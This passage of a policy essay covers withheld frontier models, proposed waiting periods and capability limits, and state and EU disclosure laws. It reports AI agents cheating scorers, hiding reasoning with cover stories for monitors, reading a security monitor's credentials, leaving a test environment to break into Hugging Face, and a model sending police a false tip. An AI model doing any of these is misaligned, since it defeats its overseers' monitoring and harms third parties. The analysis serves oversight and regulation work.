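However, a company can decline to sell a model without hiding it. Safe Superintelligence could avoid release dates and still publish a safety case, report its test scores and let outside researchers examine its systems. The commercial argument is not a reason to refuse any of these.

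Sutskever has moved some way from the original plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine a very powerful AI until they see one.

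## The withheld models of late 2026 and the dispute over releasing them

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models well ahead of anything they sold. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many of their employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

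The sources said the newest models were very hard to contain even in internal tests. Models trained with rewards were getting better at cheating to get higher scores, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them. People inside and outside the companies disagreed about what to do. Some expected to find a technical solution, some wanted to keep the best models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

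Mills did not name the sources or the withheld models and gave no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often or how seriously the models misbehaved. It is also unclear how many employees "many" means, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Axios' headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which goes further than the article.

In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied the account. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models.

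When Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public in spring 2026, it said the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to Scientific American, sceptics thought such announcements could be a business strategy. That suspicion applies less well to the Axios report, because several of Mills's sources were criticising their own executives.

### How outsiders find out

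Some evidence of the withheld models' abilities was already public. As Mills pointed out, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models had also carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

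A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence of ability because experts can check it without access to the model. But it shows only the minimum the model can do, not how the model behaves when it runs into a restriction. The company also chooses when to announce a proof. Incidents are better evidence of behaviour, but outsiders usually learn of one only if the victim notices or the company discloses it.

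Charts are a third source. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements of the company's models, including one it had not released. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own figures on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's charts, identified three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

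Anthropic has confirmed that it has a much stronger model than any available to the public. Claims that such models are hard to control still rest mostly on anonymous sources.

### How long models stay inside

The gap between internal use and release is difficult to measure because there may be no single release date. Anthropic gave a limited set of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, when its staff were already using the model heavily. It later released Fable to the general public, which it describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The gap could differ by months depending on which date counts as the release.

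Governments can also lengthen the period in which a model is withheld. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials would approve access customer by customer during this preview. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

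Anthropic's August model was still unreleased on 4 December. If the date on the chart is when the company finished training it, the gap between training and release was already at least 95 days. The model may be the "Model 2" that Anthropic disclosed that month and had no plans to release. These cases are too few to establish a typical gap, but they are compatible with Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months.

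The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow. Before a release, a company has to build filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model in skills such as designing slides. None of this helps it build a better model, so *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that a company racing towards superintelligence will increasingly see it as a distraction. The company might also fear that each release would threaten more jobs and provoke the public or the government.

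He adds that a gap of the same length matters more when progress is faster. OpenAI's chart gives a rough idea of how much more. It tracks log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, fits two lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. By this measure, a model kept internal for three months in late 2026 is as far ahead as one kept internal for 21 months at the old rate. Prediction is only one part of a model's ability, so the true ratio could be quite different.

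### A waiting period, with or without the public

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks would have time to catch up with what the models could do. A sequel on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), set out principles for legislation. He still opposed a pause, which he thought was infeasible and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

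Amodei's main proposal for slowing recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. A developer that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer. He would also require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

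Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. It has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights.

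Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have the model during that time. Under his amendment, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been in public use for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable had also been available to the public.

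Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and needs 60 days to prepare it for release. The table shows when the model could start helping to build its successor.

| Rule | Earliest date | Public access by then |
|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | 1 March | None |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | 15 March | None |
| Amodei's proposal, at 60 days | 30 April | Only if the company releases it that day |
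| Amodei's proposal, at 90 days | 30 May | Up to 30 days, if the company chooses |
| Patel's amendment | 29 July | 90 days |
| Patel's amendment, if the company never releases the model | Never | None |

Under Amodei's proposal, a company could keep a model secret throughout the wait and go on to use it for research. Patel's amendment would prevent this. It would also give the company a reason to prepare its safeguards quickly, since delaying the release would also delay the next model.

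None of these dates marks a pause in research, because the company could keep using its older models to develop the successor. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the resulting delays with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait as AI research sped up, these delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, presumably because the rest of the research would continue.

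These figures are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A real law would probably cover less, because Amodei's wording applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the law by making many small upgrades, each too minor to count.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait so inadequate that it almost left him speechless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that the dangerous stage of self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

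The evidence from 2026 also suggests that 14 days is too short to discover much. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May and started breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, 46 days later. Anthropic took about two months to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false tip. By contrast, ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. This supports Patel's amendment, at least for faults that ordinary users can see, but most users could not see a model tampering with a company's training code.

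Any of these rules would need someone to check what a company's staff were doing with the model. Outsiders can see when a model is released, but not whether an engineer has asked it to improve a training program, so without such checks they would have to trust the company to observe the waiting period. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic has already begun working with some.

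Amodei also says that new regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei would hold companies responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This is a negligence standard, whereas Porcaro recommends strict liability. Amodei's approach would still prevent a developer from arguing that it owed nothing more once it had waited 90 days.

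### Too dangerous for whom?

Mills's sources suggest a serious objection to Patel's amendment, which is that the best models may be too dangerous to release at all. Patel answers that a company whose safeguards are too weak for release should be even more afraid to let the model build its successor. He compares withholding a model but using it this way to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby.

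Whether he is right depends on why the model is too dangerous to release. Suppose it does what its users ask, and the company's filters let through one in 100,000 requests for help with a weapon. If the public made a million such requests a year, about ten would get through. Inside the company there might be none, because a few thousand vetted employees have little reason to ask. So the same model and filters could be too dangerous for the public but fairly safe for research.

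A model that pursues its own goals, hides its reasoning and tries to escape from tests can cause harm without a malicious user, and it can do more damage where it has access to training data and experimental code. Patel's inference works well for such a model. Many of the problems that Mills's sources described are of this kind, so a company that withholds a model because of them also has a strong reason not to use it for research.

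In response to this distinction, Patel argues that before a model can safely build its successor, a company must solve every problem it would have to solve for a public release, and others too. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he argues, nobody should trust them to detect agents poisoning the next model's training data.

This argument is only partly convincing. Both tasks may use the same monitoring software, so a failure at one suggests that the other may fail too. But a public filter has to detect dangerous requests that people have disguised, while an internal monitor has to detect dangerous conduct that nobody requested. A company can also use precautions internally that would be impractical for millions of customers, such as having people review every change the model makes to training code. However, OpenAI had fewer safeguards in its July tests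 than in its products, so companies may not take these precautions.

Outside checks have focused on misuse. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, lists the outside evaluators named in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5: two organisations for biological risks, three for cybersecurity and none for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore assessed self-improvement, the risk Patel considers worse, by itself.

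A sensible rule would require a company to state why it is withholding a model. If the reason is misuse, independent evaluators could examine whether the model behaves well enough for internal research, and the company could perhaps be exempt from releasing it publicly. If the company can't control the model, it should get no exemption. This rule would weaken Patel's amendment, though, because a company that wanted secrecy would have an incentive to emphasise misuse. An exemption would also not address the danger that a few insiders might misuse the model, which is one reason Patel wants to close the gap.

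### Copying and the limits of recall

Rivals can also copy a public model through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a stronger one. Under Patel's amendment, a foreign competitor could spend 90 days collecting a model's answers before its American developer was allowed to use it for research. Patel's suggestion that public models refuse to do frontier AI research would not prevent this, because answers to ordinary programming and mathematics questions are also useful for training.

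The company could limit how many questions each customer asks and look for suspicious accounts, which would slow down a rival but probably not stop a determined one. If the rule is meant to protect an American lead, distillation is a serious problem. If it is meant to stop any one company from gaining overwhelming power, a smaller lead might help, although Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that developers take less care in a closer race.

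Another objection, that a company can't undo a release, is true of published weights, but Patel's amendment doesn't require a company to publish any. A company that runs the model on its own servers can turn it off, as OpenAI did within days with the flattering version of GPT-4o, though it can't take back answers people have already received. A lasting flaw in the model's conversational style is therefore a weak reason against release, while the ability to design a virus is a strong one.

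A limited preview reduces this risk because the company knows who the customers are. But a preview for approved partners, like the one the government requested for GPT-5.6, would probably not count as public use under Patel's amendment. If so, a government that held back the public release would also delay the company's own research. Officials worried about competition with China might be reluctant to do that, even when they had good reason to restrict a model.

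### Agreed limits on capability

Amodei and Patel proposed controlling when a company may use a new model, while Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders and leaders, proposed limiting how capable models become. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. It says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

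They suggested perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, following Pachocki's post of 22 November. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. To test the result, researchers give it *N* tokens of text that it hasn't seen and record the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each correct token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

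*L* = −(1/*N*) ∑ log *pᵢ*

and the perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, its perplexity was falling by about 2% a year until early 2026 and by about 14% a year afterwards.

Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety standards was more urgent.

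An advantage of this measure is that a company can calculate the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before deciding whether to sell the model. A limit based on loss could therefore cover internal-only models as easily as commercial ones. It could also stop a company from having a powerful model, whereas Patel's amendment restricts what the company may do with one.

Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, offered to collaborate on shared measures and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

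*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss after pretraining, so a limit based only on loss would have treated them as equals. But o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Such a limit could also give companies that reached it a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. This is worrying after the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI found that its research model had learned from rewards to exploit its surroundings. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then make a large jump when the limit rose.

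Companies would also need to use the same test to make their results comparable, because some text is easier to predict than other text. Cotra and colleagues note that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase. Companies would have to keep the shared test out of their training data, or a model could get a low loss by having seen the answers. An independent body could hold and run the test, but every company would then have to give that body access to its unreleased models.

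In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed Altman and Brockman's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a temporary limit is still a limit while it lasts. But Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew, so it matters a great deal whose confidence counts. If each company decides for itself, it can raise its limit whenever a rival gets close. Amodei's proposal is stronger on this point because a government could overrule the company.

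### The weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found the weaknesses in the preceding months with help from unreleased models they were testing. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not name the affected algorithms.

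The two companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards are meant to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to switch critical systems sooner.

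This is a difficult case for Patel's inference. A model that can find such weaknesses could be perfectly obedient and still be very dangerous if released, because a criminal might ask it to find more. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that they would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies evidently did not think that keeping the models internal was enough protection.

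They had good reasons to withhold the methods. When researchers find a flaw in one company's software, they normally tell the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix it. Here the flaw is in the mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to replace it, which takes years in a large organisation. Anyone who learned the methods could attack those who had not yet finished.

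Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. The names would help a bank or hospital decide which systems to replace first, but attackers would also learn where to look. Attackers can get a hint even from the announcement alone, much as Georgy Flyorov did from the missing papers on fission. In this case defenders can act without the names, because the advice is to move everything to the new standards. But without the names, nobody outside can tell how urgent the move is for a particular system.

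The government's announcements on 2 December did not make this much clearer. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint notice by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The two assessments are compatible if the danger is serious but not yet close. But if the weaknesses allow it, someone could store encrypted messages now and read them after learning the method, and switching to new standards would not protect messages already sent.

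The people at risk include everyone, in any country, whose messages or money depend on the affected cryptography. The companies told the US government first. It is a reasonable choice for organising a response in the United States, but its National Security Agency also breaks foreign codes and could have its own uses for the discovery. A foreign central bank has to trust American officials to put its safety ahead of any intelligence advantage.

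Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. They may have done this for security reasons, because a date could indicate which generation of models was capable of the work and how soon a rival might repeat it. But without dates, nobody outside the companies can check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

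## What disclosure laws require about internal models

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves how much to reveal about the models that found weaknesses in encryption, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the largest models to report on serious risks. All three jurisdictions require much more disclosure about models a company sells than about those it keeps for internal use.

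### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to those models' developers if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

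These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. But it describes general procedures and need not mention any particular model.

Developers must also publish a report on each new model, but only when they deploy it. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is evaluation. A company could therefore use a model internally for years without publishing a report on it.

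Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are confidential too, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

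The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to report, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. The penalty for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to promise less in it, since vague commitments are harder to break.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its wording matches California's, including the size thresholds and the quarterly summaries, but the New York State Senate's text is stricter in several places.

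The most important difference is the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it is still investigating. In California, a company that takes longer to work out what happened may get more time to report it.

Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries less often. Large developers must also register every two years and pay the office's running costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a company can owe $1,000 a day for failing to register, and that the office can write rules requiring further reports.

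The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A developer could try to avoid it by keeping an internal model, and everyone who works on it, in other states.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

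The act states these duties broadly, and most companies look for the details in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter. A company that signs the code must give the Commission's AI Office a framework describing how it manages risks, and a detailed report on each model it places on the market. Charnock and colleagues point out that the model report must explain how the company has used the model internally, including to develop other models. For a model that never goes on the market, the AI Office would mainly see the framework.

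Companies that sign must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the report must contain, including the chain of events, the people affected and the root cause. The company then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Neither American law requires follow-up reports.

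| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Regular reports on internal models | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Framework only, unless the model counts as marketed |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
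| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What the public sees | Framework, and a yearly anonymous summary of incidents | The same, with the first summary in 2028 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

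For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. A $1 million penalty in California would be 0.005% of its revenue, so California has to rely mostly on companies' fear of bad publicity, which is a weak deterrent when the reports are confidential.

### The July break-in under each law

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

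- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in July.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured. OpenAI did lose control, but again there were no injuries.
- A catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, results in actual harm. The risk must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escape from the developer's control. The agents did both of these things, but the damage seems to have been far too small.
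- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the developer was running a test designed to produce such deception.

The rule about deception comes closest to applying, because it doesn't require harm. The agents set out to fool the test's scorer, and they read stored credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The exception for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to make models hack, not to make them deceive OpenAI. But the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, and cheating a scorer is not clearly the same as escaping supervision. OpenAI would also have been the first to judge whether the attack revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

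SB 53 also limits catastrophic risks to those that are "foreseeable and material", though this limit did not matter in July. Read literally, the law does not require a developer to report a kind of disaster that nobody could have foreseen, unless another definition covers it. The rule about losing control would cover many such disasters, but only those that kill or injure someone. An unforeseeable accident that destroyed $2 billion of data but hurt no one might fall outside the law.

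New York's act uses the same four definitions, so even if it had been in force, the break-in probably would not have qualified under it either.

Under the EU's code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable, normally within five days, even if nobody is injured. But the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, so they may not cover the research model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI never intended to release.

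Kwon and Casper think the act reaches further than this suggests. According to a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, a model counts as marketed once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use. Since internal models usually come with tools and access to other software, Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most of those in working use.

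That reading is plausible for an AI agent that writes a company's code in Paris, but much less convincing for a hacking test in San Francisco. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that its test met both conditions, though the agents' use of strangers' accounts would weaken that argument.

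GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the break-in. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the EU market, its duties for that model might have required it to report the break-in. It would be odd if the EU learned of it only because the less active of the two models was for sale.

### What an earlier deadline could have changed

Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in, its deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and would have had until 4 August to tell the state, but it told the public on 21 July.

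A duty to report earlier warning signs could have mattered more. If the alarm that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated on 27 June had been a reportable incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the attack on Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began.

A report alone would not have stopped the agents, but it would have required somebody at OpenAI to write down what was happening and explain it to an official, who might have asked why the test was still running. Preparing the report might also have alerted the leaders who later failed to grasp the importance of the agents' message board.

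Deciding which warning signs to include is difficult because agents misbehave often in tests, and an office that received thousands of reports about forbidden web pages could easily miss a serious one. A narrower rule could require a report only when an agent leaves its test environment or takes control of a system it was not supposed to touch, both of which had happened at OpenAI by 5 July.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

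On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to request changes to the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the state should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards".

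OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security. It proposed covering conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

This definition does not require a death, and it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It fits the earlier events less well. The service that agents took over on 4 July belonged to OpenAI, not a third party, so OpenAI might have had to report the takeover only if a regulator decided that the same conduct could have worked on someone else's computers. The definition would probably also exclude the false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model did not have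 to break through any security to send it.

Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing the narrower SB 53 instead. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not yet happened. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the June alarm showed such an increase, but it could not have relied on the fact that no one had been injured.

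*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the request to the attack. When a company asks for regulation, people usually suspect that it wants a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that cost its smaller competitors more than they cost the company itself. That suspicion is weaker than usual here because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI was already adding expensive monitoring, so it did have a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same, but a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons.

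There were no reports by early December that California had adopted the changes. OpenAI had made its request only ten days before the legislative session ended. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and companies count as frontier ones, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover what counts as a critical safety incident.

### Three gaps in the rules for internal models

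Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how these laws treat internal models. They also examine a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

The first gap is that the laws don't make clear which uses they cover. California and New York require a developer to describe how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It might refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. This ambiguity matters less for the three-monthly summaries, which cover internal use whether or not it is extensive, but neither law specifies whether a test counts as internal use.

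The second gap is that the laws are written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then trains it on more of the company's code each day in February and gives it new tools. By March the model may be able to do things that the company ruled out in January. Because each change was small, the company may never have thought a new assessment was required. The EU code handles this better because companies that follow it update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, for instance after it gets more tools or more computing power to reason with, though the company still decides which changes are material.

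The third gap is that regulators often can't tell whether they are entitled to information without already having some of it. The proposed federal law would let officials demand a company's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about. New York's register solves part of this problem by identifying developers to the state, but it doesn't cover which models they have.

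These gaps are harder to close because regulators can see when a company releases a model, but not when it privately decides to rely on one. Computing power may be the best substitute for release as a trigger for disclosure, since companies know roughly how much they have used to train a model before anyone starts working with it. A law could require a short confidential notice whenever a training run passed a set amount. The regulator would then know that the model existed, but very little about how it behaved.

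### What a useful report would contain

SB 53 requires a summary of a developer's assessments but doesn't specify which facts the summary must include. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories.

| Category | Example of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models exceed public ones in skills such as hacking | Outsiders can see how fast internal progress is | Competitors may learn about the company's research strategy |
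| Usage | How long models work without a person steering them | Outsiders can estimate how much damage an accident could do | The company may reveal valuable methods |
| Safety mitigations | Which monitors are running and how staff have tested them | Experts can look for weaknesses | An attacker or a misaligned model may learn how to avoid the monitors |
| Governance | Who has access and which uses the company forbids | Outsiders can judge the danger of misuse by insiders | The company may avoid examining its practices closely, so that it has nothing bad to report |

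They want developers to report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. To limit the work, they give priority to four subjects:

- the behaviour that the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- the safeguards in place;
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

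The last is especially useful because a regulator can track the number over time. If a company's figure fell from 80% to 20% in a year, an official with no access to the models would know that something important had changed.

If OpenAI had been required to answer these questions in June, an accurate account of its safeguards would have shown that its system for checking models' reasoning did not cover its hacking tests. Two employees had reportedly given a similar warning to executives who, unlike a regulator, had a release schedule to meet.

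The risk listed under governance is harder to manage than the others. A company can protect trade secrets by sending them only to the regulator, but confidentiality does not help if the company would rather not have the information. The law would need to require certain tests as well as reports about them. Otherwise, a disclosure rule could give developers another reason, besides lawsuits, to avoid testing.

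Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems a little optimistic, since the record matters only if someone eventually compares it with what happened inside the company. Developers can also be honest but wrong, as OpenAI was when it first explained its agents' motive.

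### Who checks the reports

Neither state law requires an independent audit. To address opponents' concerns, California legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. New York's final act also dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers must explain how they use outside assessors, but they choose the assessors and decide what to show them.

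*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims about those practices. The report recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. At present the state mostly has to trust companies, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect them or run their models.

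Independent experts may also be hard to find, because AI companies are hiring them. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI. Another writer had joined the Office of Emergency Services. That move helps the state, which needs people who understand the reports.

California's attorney general can demand documents, but usually does so after something has gone wrong. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office opened its investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI about the security of its models. The state sued in November, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported.

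METR has shown what a reviewer can learn from material that the public doesn't see. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In October, METR examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

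The difference between those two reasons matters for the next model, because good safeguards might still work on a more capable system, whereas limited ability stops being a protection as soon as the ability improves. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

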